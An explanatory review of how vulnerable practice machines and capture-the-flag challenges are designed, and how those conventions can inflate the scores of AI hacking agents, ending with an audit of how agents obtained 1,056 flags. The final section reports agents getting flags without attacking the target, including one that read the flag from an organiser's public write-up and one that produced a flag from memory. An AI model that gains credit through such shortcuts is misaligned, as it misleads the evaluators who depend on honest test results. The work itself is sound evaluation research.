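# Design Conventions of Vulnerable Practice Machines and Capture-the-Flag Challenges as Tests of AI Hacking Agents

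## Vulnerable practice machines, capture-the-flag challenges and the rules their authors follow

A vulnerable practice machine, which players call a "box", is a system image that its author has deliberately built with security holes so that people can practise breaking into it. A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security puzzle in which the player recovers a hidden string, the flag, and submits it to a scoring system as proof of success. Students use both to learn, and hobbyists play them for fun. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, also train on them, because attacking a system without its owner's permission is a crime.

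Since 2023, researchers have also tested language models on these targets. An agent here is a language model that runs commands on a computer in a loop, through surrounding software called the harness. The targets are convenient for testing agents because many are free, most have a known solution, and a flag lets researchers score a long, untidy attack as a pass or a fail. However, their authors designed them for people, and over the years have written down what they think makes a target fair, instructive and pleasant to play. Nobody applies these rules to a live network, meaning the computers, accounts and services that an organisation runs for its own work. Anyone using an agent's score to judge what it could do on a live network therefore needs to know the rules first.

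### The main families of targets

The security company Rapid7 publishes Metasploitable, a target for users of Metasploit, its collection of ready-made exploits (programs or inputs that take advantage of security holes). Rapid7's *Introducing Metasploitable 2!* (2012) presented the second version as a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. Most of its security holes are in the operating system and network services. A scan in Rapid7's *Metasploitable 2 Exploitability Guide* lists 30 open ports (numbered addresses at which services accept connections), and nearly every service behind them offers an attacker a way in. Some services have backdoors, some grant access to anyone, and several accounts use the user name as the password. The machine holds no flag, and a player wins by reaching a command prompt with the rights of root, the Linux administrator account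 that has full control of the system.

That abundance suits beginners but makes it hard to measure an agent's performance on the machine. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) examines a project whose only target was Metasploitable 2 and whose authors had listed the machine's attack classes. Published walkthroughs (step-by-step solutions, also called write-ups) include classes missing from that list. Any claim that an agent found a certain percentage of the machine's vulnerabilities therefore rests on an uncertain total.

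By 2016 Rapid7 wanted players to work harder. Its *Test Your Might With The Shiny New Metasploitable3* (2016) described a Windows machine on which the first successful exploit will most likely give access only to a low-privileged account, while a firewall protects the services that would give higher privileges. Whoever builds the machine can turn the firewall off with a difficulty setting. Metasploitable3 also has several flags, which are playing-card pictures of the company's developers. They stand in for the corporate data that a real intruder would steal, which Rapid7 could not ship for legal reasons. Players have to extract the flags from places such as obfuscated or embedded files, and one of the machine's services gives a hint about them.

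Damn Vulnerable Web Application (DVWA) is much smaller, a single website with a separate page for each common type of web attack. The project's own description, DVWA's *Damn Vulnerable Web Application*, states that it intentionally contains both documented and undocumented holes. The user picks one of four levels. According to DVWA's *Security Levels*, the low level has no protection, medium and high add filters that a player can still get round, and "impossible" shows the same page with properly secured code. The user can open the source code of every level from within the site and compare them. The top level is one of the few places in these families where an author has deliberately left no hole to find, and it is there more for reading than for attacking. For example, Linköping University's *TDDC90*, a web security lab, has students explain in writing how the secure version of a login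 page works.

VulnHub is a catalogue of downloadable machines by many authors. Its stated purpose is to collect things that people may legally break. Users run the machines at home on an isolated network. According to VulnHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the usual aim is to reach the highest possible level of privilege. Each machine's author decides the rest. VulnHub's *Virtual Machines* describes DC-1, a beginners' machine, as having several ways to root and five flags, some of which contain clues to what comes next. VulnHub asks its community to contribute walkthroughs and invites anyone who is stuck to ask for a hint.

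The company Hack The Box hosts its own practice machines, called boxes. Players connect over a private link and receive a box's address and very little else. Each box normally holds two flags, one in a file that an ordinary user can read and one in a file that only the administrator can read. Hack The Box keeps new boxes "active" for a time and then retires them. According to the player deusx7 in *Root Tryhackme*, a free account gives access to the 20 active boxes, and a paid membership adds the retired boxes and their official write-ups.

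In jeopardy-style CTFs, named after the television quiz, the organisers offer a list of separate puzzles in categories such as cryptography, forensics, web attacks and "pwn" (making a program misbehave until it runs the attacker's commands). Each puzzle yields one flag, and most are not whole machines. In the other main format, attack and defence, teams protect their own systems while attacking those of their rivals. Happe and Cito judge this format more realistic, but it takes much more work to organise, and most educational events use jeopardy.

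### One box from first scan to administrator rights

Help, a Linux box that Hack The Box rates as easy, is an example of how the parts of a practice machine combine. A short synopsis by leopoldabgn in *HTB*, a player's personal page, describes the route through the box.

The player begins with an address and scans it, checking every port to see which services respond. The interesting finds on Help are a web interface that programs use to query a site's data, and help-desk software of the sort companies use to handle complaints. The query interface exposes too much, and by querying it repeatedly the player gets a user name and password for the help desk. After logging in, the player can exploit a second flaw. The help-desk software passes what a visitor types to its database without proper checks, so the player can query the database and infer the answers from how the page behaves. One of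 the answers is a password that also works for remote login to the machine itself.

That login is the first access, or "foothold". It belongs to an ordinary user and lets the player collect the first of the two flags. The next step is privilege escalation, the move from an ordinary account to the administrator's. On Help, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, also has a known vulnerability, and exploiting it makes the player root. The player can then read the second flag, which completes the box.

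The intended path is the sequence of steps that an author designs to lead to the flag, and a route the author did not plan is an unintended solution. Help also has a shortcut through its help-desk software, which accepts uploaded files from people who have not logged in. A player who uploads the right file can run commands on the server without first stealing a password. The synopsis presents the upload simply as an alternative, so the author may have planned both routes.

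### What the authors' rules demand

Hack The Box pays outsiders for vulnerable machines and has to tell them what it will accept. *New Machine Submission Process* (b3rt0ll0, 2021) gives the company's difficulty guide and the fee for each level. Cody Wright, a Hack The Box content engineer who has built more than ten machines, repeats the guide in his advice to newcomers.

| Level | Steps | Kind of exploitation | Clues and rabbit holes | Fee in 2021 |
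|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2–3 | A public exploit for a known hole, used as it comes; only the most basic scripting | No rule given | $250–300 |
| Medium | About 3 | Custom but straightforward; simple scripts | Path clear from context or hints; no rabbit holes | $500–600 |
| Hard | 3–5 | Custom; several holes chained together; complex concepts | More searching; no pointless rabbit holes | $700–850 |
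| Insane | 5 or more, or 3 very hard ones | Anything goes | Rabbit holes acceptable, preferably with a purpose | $900–1,100 |

A rabbit hole is a lead that looks promising and goes nowhere. Grading boxes by difficulty is good teaching for human players. A beginner who finishes an easy box in an evening has learned one or two techniques and will come back for more, and labels that stay roughly consistent from week to week let people choose a box they have some chance of finishing. The fees also encourage authors to keep a box's difficulty in line with its label, since the upper end of each fee range is a quality bonus, and Wright warns authors that a box harder than its label puts both their ratings and that bonus at risk.

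The rules are strictest about guessing. Fischer's *Machine Submission Process*, Hack The Box's current instructions to authors, rules out "unnecessary or unreasonable guessing" and says the difficulty should come from the exploitation itself. The company's older *Machine Submission Checklist* is more concrete. A box may require players to try many passwords or folder names only if the right one appears in widely used word lists, and it may never require blind trial of unknown inputs. Players learn nothing while they wait for a long search to finish, and thousands of automated requests slow down a machine that others share. Many organisations hinder password guessing with account lockouts, which close an account after several wrong passwords. The checklist bans them because one player's wrong guesses could lock the account for everyone else on the shared machine.

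Organisers of jeopardy events take much the same view of rabbit holes. rCTF's *Challenges*, a guide for a CTF-hosting platform, lists decoys among the recurring mistakes of challenge authors because they "burn solver time without teaching anything". It also objects to fake flags and recommends that the scoring system give credit for anything a player finds that has the form of a flag. The guide advises against combining two unrelated puzzles, since a solver who is stuck on the first half cannot know whether the approach is right for either. An experienced tester may lose only time to a decoy, but a student has no independent way to tell a planted dead end from a sound idea badly carried out, and may conclude that the correct technique does not work.

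Several rules concern how much guidance a box should give the player. Fischer's instructions call for a coherent path that implicitly "guides" contestants to the solution. Wright recommends a storyline, by which he means that the machine should make sense to an ordinary user and do something useful. In a separate article on building boxes, Hack The Box suggests inventing a fictional owner and gives the example of RE, a box that belongs to a malware analyst. The blog on the box explains the analyst's work and hints at the attack, and the vulnerabilities are in the automated process that handles incoming samples. The company thinks a good story guides the player through each part of the box. A story also helps people remember a technique by showing why a real administrator might have left the system vulnerable to it.

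The same article warns against unrealistically helpful clues, such as passwords in the comments of a web page, because administrators do not really leave their passwords there. The rCTF guide advises against hiding hints in titles. A challenge named "Orange Juice" that is solved with a technique called House of Orange rewards people who happen to know the name and leaves the rest feeling cheated, so any hint should be stated openly in the description. In cryptography puzzles, the author should explain even odd-looking constants, on the principle that "solvers should know everything except the secret".

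Stability matters because people share the targets. The checklist rejects any box whose vulnerability can be exploited only once or whose exploit crashes a service, and it requires that user passwords not expire. Wright adds that authors should run background jobs to keep the vulnerable service alive and clear away what earlier players left behind, partly so that nobody finds the solution in another player's half-finished attack. He also tells authors to disable the log of typed commands, which could reveal the solution. For jeopardy challenges, the rCTF guide recommends that authors give every connection its own isolated copy of the program and keep the underlying software at one exact version, since a routine update could break the exploit. If a correct exploit fails because of timing or another player's interference, the learner draws the wrong lesson.

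Hack The Box prefers flags to be in fixed places. On Linux, the user flag goes in the user's home folder and the administrator flag in root's. On Windows, they go on the respective desktops. Authors can put flags elsewhere, but the company rejects machines that hide them without a usable hint about where to look. A player with administrator rights has already completed the challenge, so searching the file system would only delay the score. The company also changes the flag values regularly, which makes it harder for players to share them.

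Finally, an author has to prove that the box works. Every submission comes with a write-up, which under the older checklist contains the commands, pictures of the expected output, all user names and passwords, and both flags. A release committee first reads the write-up, looking for new techniques and realism. If the committee approves it, staff play through the box to check that it matches the write-up and works on the company's platform. In *Rules of Thumb*, proditis, an independent author of CTF events, also wants a complete solution on file, preferably by someone other than the challenge's author. Proditis argues that challenges exist to be solved, and that a creator has failed if a challenge was so hard that nobody could have solved it in the time available.

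These checks give players a solvability guarantee, the knowledge that at least one working way in exists. This makes it reasonable to keep trying, because even someone who has been stuck on a Hack The Box machine for six hours knows that a person has already solved it from start to finish. Without that knowledge, many students would stop much earlier, often with good reason.

Authors disagree about unintended solutions. Wright urges builders to hunt for them before release and make the image as airtight as possible, but admits that some will be missed. The checklist leaves them in place after release. The company does not promise to patch a released machine, and would withdraw one temporarily only if a newly discovered hole in common software made it trivial. In contrast, proditis thinks authors should not harden their boxes to force everyone down one route, and enjoys seeing what players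 come up with. Jeopardy organisers sometimes publish a repaired "revenge" version of a challenge that had a shortcut. The rCTF guide advises them to encrypt the new source code with the old flag as the password, because anyone who could compare the two versions would immediately see the intended path.

These texts all describe what authors and organisers aim for, and practice falls short of it. Hack The Box wrote its checklist because people kept submitting puzzle-like, unrealistic or broken machines, and the rCTF guide is explicitly a list of recurring mistakes. A machine that has passed Hack The Box's review probably follows the rules fairly closely. There is much less reason to assume this of a machine uploaded to a catalogue ten years ago or a challenge from a small student event.

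### Which targets follow which conventions

The families differ enough that a result on one does not automatically bear on another.

| Target | Flag | Single intended path | Clues for the player | Known working solution | Published walkthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | None | No: nearly every service is a way in | Adjustable hints in one of its web applications | Yes, many | Yes, from the maker at release |
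| Metasploitable 3 | Several card images | No | One service gives a hint to the flags | Yes | The maker promised posts on finding the flags |
| DVWA | None to submit | One type of attack per page | Each page names its attack; source code open to view | Yes, except at the top level | Code of all levels side by side |
| VulnHub machines | Author's choice (five on DC-1) | Author's choice (several ways to root on DC-1) | Author's choice; nudges on request | Expected by custom | Yes, the site asks for them |
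| Hack The Box machines | Two, in standard places | The author tries to have one | Storyline and context; a hint if a flag lies elsewhere | Yes, after write-up and test-solve | Official ones for retired boxes |
| Jeopardy CTF challenges | One per challenge | Usually one core idea | Title and category; ideally an open hint in the description | Usual, but up to the organiser | Common after the event |

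Metasploitable 2 and Hack The Box machines differ the most. An agent that takes over Metasploitable 2 has found one of perhaps two dozen ways in, and could have used almost any of them. A Hack The Box machine may have only one workable route, in which each step depends on the one before, but its author has removed most of the false leads. It is hard to say in general which is closer to a live network, because most networks have far fewer vulnerabilities than Metasploitable 2 but still contain the false leads that a Hack The Box author would remove.

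### How researchers run an agent against a target

The experimenter starts the target as a virtual machine or as a container, a lighter kind of isolated environment that cannot easily run Windows. The agent then receives instructions stating the goal, along with either the target's network address or, if the test covers only getting from ordinary user to administrator, a command prompt on the target. The model proposes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output as text, and the model reads that output before proposing the next command. This repeats until the agent produces the flag, gains administrator rights, or reaches a limit on steps or time.

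Two scores on the same machine can differ because of the harness alone, since harnesses differ in how they help the model keep track of its work. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and the output of a few scans may fill much of it. Some harnesses therefore condense earlier results or store them outside the model for later lookup, and others add a planning component that sets the overall strategy. PentestGPT, an influential early system from 2023, kept a tree of open tasks and relied on a human to work with the model.

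Happe and Cito, both at TU Wien, surveyed 19 papers from 2023 to May 2025 that describe 18 testbeds (sets of targets on which a system is tried). They classed seven testbeds as reusing existing CTF cases or practice machines, ten as built from scratch, and one as a combination of two earlier benchmarks. The figure of ten overstates how much was new, because it includes two benchmarks, Cybench and the NYU CTF dataset, whose tasks come from real CTF events, and three more testbeds that the survey's own table lists as drawn from practice platforms. On that reading, at least 12 of the 18 testbeds use material originally made for human players.

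In 16 of the 18, the agent attacked a single computer. All were jeopardy-style, with no defender to change passwords or cut off connections while the agent worked. The two authors suspect that such clean, separate test cases leave out much of what makes real attacks difficult.

The experiments were small, with a median of 15 tasks per testbed. Researchers typically ran each model between one and six times, with a median of five, although the survey's table also lists one paper with ten runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If an agent solves a box in three runs out of five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate on that box runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. Step limits, where set, ranged from 15 to 60 commands. That is short for a task that may take a person many hours, so an agent that failed may only have run out of turns.

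Every paper reported success as a plain yes or no for each task, and only six of the 18 testbeds also tracked intermediate steps. Some researchers did this by counting how many steps of a published walkthrough the agent had completed, which assumes that the walkthrough's route is the right one. In an optional Cybench mode, the agent answers a question at each stage, such as which files contain the account passwords. Happe and Cito note that these questions steer the agent. The yes-or-no measure is also limited, because a flag shows only that the agent obtained the string, and only an audit of the recorded run can show how.

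The models in these papers range from GPT-3.5 to o1, and all of them are now well behind the best available. Their success rates are therefore a poor guide to how an agent of 2026 would do on the same machines. The design problems depend less on the model. Happe and colleagues found one when they tested agents on lin.security, a practice machine with several parallel ways to gain administrator rights. The agents took the same simple routes every time, so the experiment didn't test the harder ones. The researchers then built a new testbed with a separate virtual machine for each type of vulnerability, which removed the easy alternatives but also made every target simpler than the original machine.

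One of the two testbeds with a whole network, GOAD (Game of Active Directory), has the opposite difficulty. It imitates a company's Windows network with five servers and 30 user accounts. Partial documentation points to dozens of possible attack routes, many of which an attacker has to combine, but there is no authoritative list. Researchers who test an agent on GOAD can therefore count the accounts and machines it takes over, but cannot calculate what share of the possible attacks it has found.

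## When relying on a design convention inflates a test result

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers want it to measure. Psychologists needed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave an early account of it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models and reviews 445 benchmarks. Only a little over half of the benchmark articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

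Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. For example, an agent that breaks DVWA's SQL injection page has shown that it can carry out an attack when the page is labeled with the attack's name. The same result is weak evidence that the agent would find a similar hole in a company's website, where pages have no such labels.

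Messick also describes "construct-irrelevant easiness", which arises when clues in a test's format let people answer correctly without the ability being tested. Some pupils use such clues better than others, and Vanchu's *Test-wiseness* treats this skill as an unwanted influence that can inflate exam results. Design choices meant to help human candidates can also inflate results. Bean and colleagues point out that calculator-free mathematics exams use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, so a language model's score on those questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

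### Two conditions

Success on a practice target is convention-dependent if two conditions hold. First, the agent succeeds less often when testers remove a feature the author gave the target and change nothing else. Second, that feature is rarer in live networks than in the test. The vulnerability does not count as a removable feature, because without it there is nothing to solve.

A drop in success when a convention is removed does not by itself show that the convention inflated the score. Suppose an agent goes straight for a server called "backup" in a practice network, and its success rate falls when testers rename the server with random characters. The agent relied on the name, but administrators also name servers after what they do. If they do so as often as the designers of practice targets, the agent would get the same help in a live network and its score needs no correction.

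A design convention can also be rare on real systems without inflating a test result. No ordinary company has Metasploitable3's playing-card pictures on its servers, but if testers count administrator access as a win, deleting the pictures would not change how often an agent wins.

### What a convention can do for an agent

The most direct benefit to the agent is that it can score without carrying out the attack. The flag may be in plain view or in a published walkthrough, and the scoring system accepts the string from any source. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, audited 1,056 recovered flags and found that 16.2 per cent were obtained without an executed attack or a sound derivation. In at least two runs, the agent never reached the target.

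Category labels, storylines and the removal of rabbit holes can also narrow the search by reducing the number of things worth trying. Suppose a machine has 20 plausible leads, only one of which works, and an agent spends ten commands on each. If it tries them in random order, it will need about 105 commands on average. If the machine's author has removed all but four leads, including the one that works, it will need about 25. The agent still has to carry out a real attack, but the author has done much of the searching for it. Under the step limits of many early studies, removing leads in this way could decide whether an agent solves the box.

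Finally, an agent can rely on conventions to decide when to persist and when to stop. It can keep trying because the challenge is guaranteed to be solvable, and stop once it finds the flag. A live network has neither a guarantee nor a flag. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) describes realistic penetration testing as work in which agents explore noisy targets, choose where to focus and have to separate valid findings from leads that go nowhere. An agent used to this guarantee might spend days on a server with no vulnerability, or, without a scoring system to reject false findings, report a vulnerability that does not exist.

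These benefits require different checks. An auditor can often see from the record of a run that the agent submitted a flag without attacking anything. The record is much less helpful when a convention has narrowed the search or encouraged the agent to persist, because it shows a genuine attack and may contain no trace of the leads that the author removed. To measure how much the agent depended on that help, testers have to run the agent again without the help. A single convention can also help in more than one way. For instance, a walkthrough may reveal the flag or only identify the right service.

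### Easy targets and well-suited skills

A high score may just mean that the targets were easy. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) rewrote the code of existing CTF challenges in many ways without changing how to solve them. In three of the challenges, the player only has to run a supplied script, and nearly every model solved every version, so those scores did not depend on how the code looked. These challenges are too easy to separate one model from another, and the remedy is to use harder ones. However, the scores could still have depended on features that the researchers did not change, such as the task descriptions, which told the models to run the script or hinted at it.

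An agent may also have a real skill that suits the format. Jeopardy events include many reverse-engineering puzzles, in which the player works out what a program does without its source code. An agent that is good at this will still do well after testers remove the hints. Happe and Cito note that reverse engineering matters a great deal to security researchers, whereas penetration testers more often look for misconfigurations and known vulnerabilities. A high score on these puzzles therefore reflects real skill but is weak evidence that the agent can do much of a penetration tester's work. Messick calls this fault construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test is too narrow, and testers can correct it by changing the mix of tasks. Skill shown in a game can still be useful in practice, and Happe and Cito cite empirical research in which people applied techniques from CTF exercises in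 real penetration tests.

The distinction is harder to draw when developers have trained a model on CTF material. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that when developers train an agent on write-ups from CTFtime, a website that lists CTF events, and then test it on challenges from overlapping events, its gains may reflect "format familiarity" instead of general ability. Testers can check for this by keeping the vulnerability but removing conventions such as the category label and the usual flag format. If the gains come from general ability, they should remain after the change.

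### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. Every target in a test has some helpful feature, and an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of them. When testers remove the feature, it succeeds on 50 per cent. In live networks, 10 per cent of targets have the feature. The expected success rate on live targets is then:

0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53, or 53 per cent

The test score is 27 percentage points too high. In general, let *a* be the success rate with the feature and *b* the rate without it, and let *t* and *q* be the shares of test targets and live targets that have it. The overstatement is (*t* − *q*) × (*a* − *b*), which here is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. It is zero if removing the feature makes no difference (*a* = *b*) or if the feature is equally common in test and live targets (*t* = *q*), so the definition requires both that the feature affects success and that its frequency differs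 between the two.

Demographers have used weighted sums like this for about a century. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) examines when they are valid. In its example, researchers run a medical trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. They can weight the effect in each Los Angeles age group by that group's share of New York's population, as long as people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The method can fail if the researchers instead group people by language skill, which is only correlated with age. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be older than Los Angeles residents with the same level, and would then respond differently.

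The 53 per cent figure rests on the same assumption. It is correct only if test and live targets differ in no other way, so that the agent would succeed on 80 per cent of live targets with the feature and 50 per cent of those without it. That is unlikely. For example, the firms that most often reveal server names might be small ones that are also slow to install security updates. An agent might succeed on more than 80 per cent of those firms' servers for reasons unrelated to the names.

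Other differences would lower both rates. Happe and Cito mention exploits that work only some of the time and may crash the target, security software that reacts to intruders, and openings that exist only while certain users are active. If such obstacles stopped four in ten otherwise successful attacks, the expected rate would fall from 53 to about 32 per cent. It would fall further if some live targets had no way in, since both original rates come from machines with a guaranteed solution. The 53 per cent is the test score corrected for only one feature, so it is not a forecast of how often the agent would break into a company.

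### Removing one feature at a time

Testers have to measure the rates of 80 and 50 per cent by experiment, such as an ablation, in which they remove one feature, rerun the same agent under the same limits and compare the results. Practice targets are well suited to ablations because testers control everything on the target.

Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLSD*, used the same logic in reverse, adding one false clue or fake flag at a time to web challenges without changing the vulnerability, the solution or the flag check. The researchers wrote the challenges themselves, published no solutions before the trials and used a new flag in every run, so a model could not succeed by remembering an answer. They measured the effect only where a model had already solved the unaltered challenge, because a model that always fails cannot do worse. The false leads lowered some models' scores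 and made models work harder even when the models still found the flag.

Honarvar and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 16 challenges written in Python. Their software turned each challenge into 24 versions and confirmed that the known solution still worked. Some versions had new names for every variable and function, while others contained useless loops, conditions, functions or comments. Thirteen model configurations each attempted every version five times, which gave 1,040 attempts per type of change.

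The success rate on the original challenges was 98.0 per cent, and renaming everything reduced it only to 97.3. Each of the four kinds of useless code, inserted separately, lowered the rate by between 1.0 and 9.5 percentage points, and these losses add up to 17.1 points. When the researchers combined all four, keeping the amount of added code about the same as for one kind, the rate fell to 64.0 per cent. That loss of 34 points is about twice the sum of the separate losses. Design conventions could interact in the same way. An agent might succeed without hints, or with rabbit holes, but fail when there are rabbit holes and no hints. Testers who remove only one convention at a time could then conclude that none of them matters much.

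The size of a drop also depends on the agent's token limit. In the same experiment, 97.9 per cent of failures happened because the model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and some of those runs might have succeeded with a higher limit. An ablation should therefore record effort as well as success, and ideally repeat the comparison with a higher limit.

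Comparing runs with and without the feature also takes far more runs than most of the early studies had. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 80 to 50 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level, testers need about 39 independent runs with the feature and 39 without. For a fall from 80 to 70 per cent, they need nearly 300 of each. Testers can pool runs on different targets, but a small study will still miss all but the largest effects.

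Many comparisons that look like ablations change several things at once, as when simpler, single-vulnerability machines replaced lin.security. As Milner and colleagues recount, *CTFusion* (2026) found that agents did roughly twice as well on a reused benchmark as in live competitions. Published solutions may explain part of that gap, but the two sets contain different challenges, so difficulty could also contribute. Some conventions are also hard to remove. Testers can delete a hint from a web page in a minute, but if they delete the flag, they need another way to confirm success.

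### When live networks have the same habits

One objection is that live networks also reflect the habits of the people who set them up, since administrators copy each other's configurations. Happe and Cito observe that corporate networks often contain old protocols and services, and known vulnerabilities are part of a penetration tester's normal work. An easy Hack The Box machine that a player can break with a public exploit is therefore realistic in that respect.

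The objection is right about some conventions, and the second condition already allows for it, since it requires only that a feature be rarer in live networks, not absent from them. In the worked example, if half of all live targets had the helpful feature, the expected rate would be 65 per cent and the overstatement 15 points. If all of them had it, there would be no overstatement. Usually nobody has counted how many live targets have the feature, so the expected live rate can only be given as a range, which in the example is 50 to 80 per cent with the other assumptions unchanged.

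Researchers who count these features in live networks should also compare what an attacker can learn from each one, because similar features can differ greatly in how much they help. A company's server name describes what the machine is for. The title of a CTF challenge may hint at the technique that breaks it, which is much more useful. If researchers treated every descriptive name in a live network as equivalent to such a title, they would overestimate how much help an attacker gets there and correct the score by too little.

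Conventions can also make a score too low, which Messick calls "construct-irrelevant difficulty". His example is a test of subject knowledge that poor readers fail because the questions are hard to read. On Metasploitable3, an agent may gain full control of the machine and still miss a flag inside an obfuscated file. If only that flag counts, the agent fails, although a real intruder with the same access could do serious damage. An author who closes every route except the intended one can also lower the score, since another route might be open on a live network. In these cases *a* is smaller than *b* and the overstatement is negative. If an agent succeeded on 40 per cent of targets with such an obstacle and 60 per cent without it, and one live target in ten had the obstacle, the expected live rate would be 58 per cent, compared with a test score of 40 per cent.

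## Flags as proof of success

The instructions for a challenge usually give the flag's format, often a short label followed by text in curly brackets, so an agent can search files and program output for matches. On many practice machines the flag is also in a standard place, such as the administrator's home folder. The scoring system responds as soon as the agent submits the string, so the agent can also tell when to stop.

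Sometimes an agent can find a flag by knowing almost nothing but its format. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes a 400-point challenge from an industrial systems contest, in which players had to analyse a Windows program without running it. The agent solved it in 6 minutes and 38 seconds by listing the readable text in the program's file and keeping only the lines containing the word "flag". The challenge's designer probably intended this solution, since the hint mentioned "string theory" and the standard tool for listing readable text is called *strings*. The researchers work for the company that sells the agent, but they warn that its contest victories do not guarantee it will be as effective in real deployments.

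Intruders in live networks also look for valuable data, some of which has a recognisable format. Private encryption keys, for example, usually begin with a standard line of text. However, no string confirms that an intruder has finished. A customer database may turn out to be an old copy, and an intruder with administrator rights on one server still has to decide whether to search it, move on to another or leave. Agents in CTF challenges rarely face that decision. In the runs that Milner and colleagues audited, less than 2 per cent of the agents' steps came after exploitation, and most of those steps were reading the captured flag.

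### How agents obtained 1,056 flags

Milner and colleagues built an auditing system, CTF-ABACUS, to work out from the record of each run how the agent got its flag. They tested three American models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three Chinese ones (Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2). The 240 challenges came from four existing benchmarks: *Cybench* (2024), which has 40 professional-level tasks; InterCode-CTF, which uses puzzles for high-school students; CTFTiny; and a set from Hack The Box. Each model tried all or nearly all of the challenges once, for a total of 1,435 attempts. All the models used the same harness, in which a planner assigns work to helper agents.

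CTF-ABACUS first merges the record of a run into one sequence of commands and outputs. A language-model judge then labels each step with its technique and its phase in a standard penetration test, from information gathering through exploitation to post-exploitation. The system reads the flag's first appearance and first submission directly from the record, but relies on the judge to infer which step was the first to actually exploit the target. It determines the flag's provenance from where the flag first appeared and, if that was on the target, whether an exploit came before it.

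| Where the flag first appeared | Verdict | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| On the target, after an exploit | Executed attack | 770 |
| On the target, with no exploit before it | Exposed in plain view | 151 |
| In an outside source | Looked up | 8 |
| In the agent's reasoning | Derived | 115 |
| In the agent's reasoning | Recalled from training | 9 |
| In the agent's reasoning | Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 |

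The counts of 770 and 8 are calculated from the published percentages and totals. Of the 1,056 recovered flags, 72.9 per cent are supported by an executed attack and 10.9 per cent by a derivation, in which the agent worked out the answer without a visible attack. The remaining 16.2 per cent have neither kind of support, and nearly nine in ten of those were exposed flags.

Two AI judges from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled every run, producing 2,870 profiles. The researchers gave them the commands and outputs but not the agent's reasoning, and used two judges to detect whether either favoured models of its own family. The headline results use Claude's labels. Human experts decided all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's reasoning. Security researchers also re-judged a sample of 92 other runs without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with the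 verdicts on 93.5 per cent of the executed attacks and 86.7 per cent of the exposed flags.

The unsupported share ranged from 8.6 per cent on CTFTiny to 31.0 per cent on Cybench. Cybench was also by far the hardest of the four benchmarks, with the median model recovering 36 per cent of its flags, compared with 79 to 87 per cent on the other three. So even on a difficult benchmark, a recovered flag can be weak evidence of hacking skill.

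When the researchers gave credit only for executed attacks, every model's score fell by between 17.4 and 22.6 per cent. These figures must be percentage points, because agents recovered a flag in about three-quarters of attempts and did so through an executed attack in a little over half. That is a gap of about 20 points, but a relative fall of 27 per cent. Derivations also earn no credit under the strict rule, which is harsh for puzzles that a capable solver can work out by reasoning. If derivations count as successes, the average fall is about 12 points.

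The correction also changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.60, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. It was 0.88 on Cybench and −0.06 on the Hack The Box set. The models' overall falls differed by at most 5.2 points, so only models whose original overall scores were that close could have changed places. The size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. It averaged 11.4 points on CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF, while differences between models explained no more of the variation than chance would.

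Deleting badly built challenges is not enough to solve the problem. Agents recovered at least one flag on 196 of the 240 challenges, and on a third of those, some recoveries had support and others had none, even when derivations counted as support. Only five challenges exposed their flag to all six models. On one of these, *robust_cbc*, and on *rev-76*, all six models recovered the flag without executing an attack. Ordinary scoring counts six successes on each, even though *robust_cbc* exposed its flag and all six models derived the flag on *rev-76*.

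### How far to trust the audit

The judges had no reference solutions, so they could not check whether an agent had used the challenge author's method. This matters most for the 151 exposed flags. In an easy forensics puzzle, finding readable text in a file may be the whole exercise. A judge could easily classify the flag in the "string theory" program as exposed, although the agent probably did what the challenge author wanted. Milner and colleagues accept that on trivial challenges a real exploit can look like a shortcut, and that even human reviewers cannot always tell the two apart. Some of the unsupported flags, particularly on InterCode-CTF's school-level puzzles, may therefore come from legitimate solutions to very easy tasks.

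The human check also covered few exposed flags. Its agreement rates best fit a sample of 77 executed attacks, of which the reviewers confirmed 72, and 15 exposed flags, of which they confirmed 13. For the exposed flags, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 60 to 98 per cent. But the disagreements do not obviously favour the paper's argument. If the reviewers disagreed at the same rates across all the runs, about 50 flags would move out of the executed group and about 20 into it, raising the share without an executed attack from 27 to about 30 per cent.

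Some shortcuts happened because the test was broken. In one InterCode-CTF run, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it had to examine. It called the challenge "well-known" and produced the flag from its own reasoning. In a Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not find the target on the network, so it went to the organisers' public code repository and read the flag in a write-up. Both runs counted as successes under ordinary scoring. They show that an agent can pass flag matching without ever accessing the target, but they are poor evidence of how often agents take shortcuts when the intended solution is possible. The researchers excluded 47 runs they could not evaluate but kept these two.

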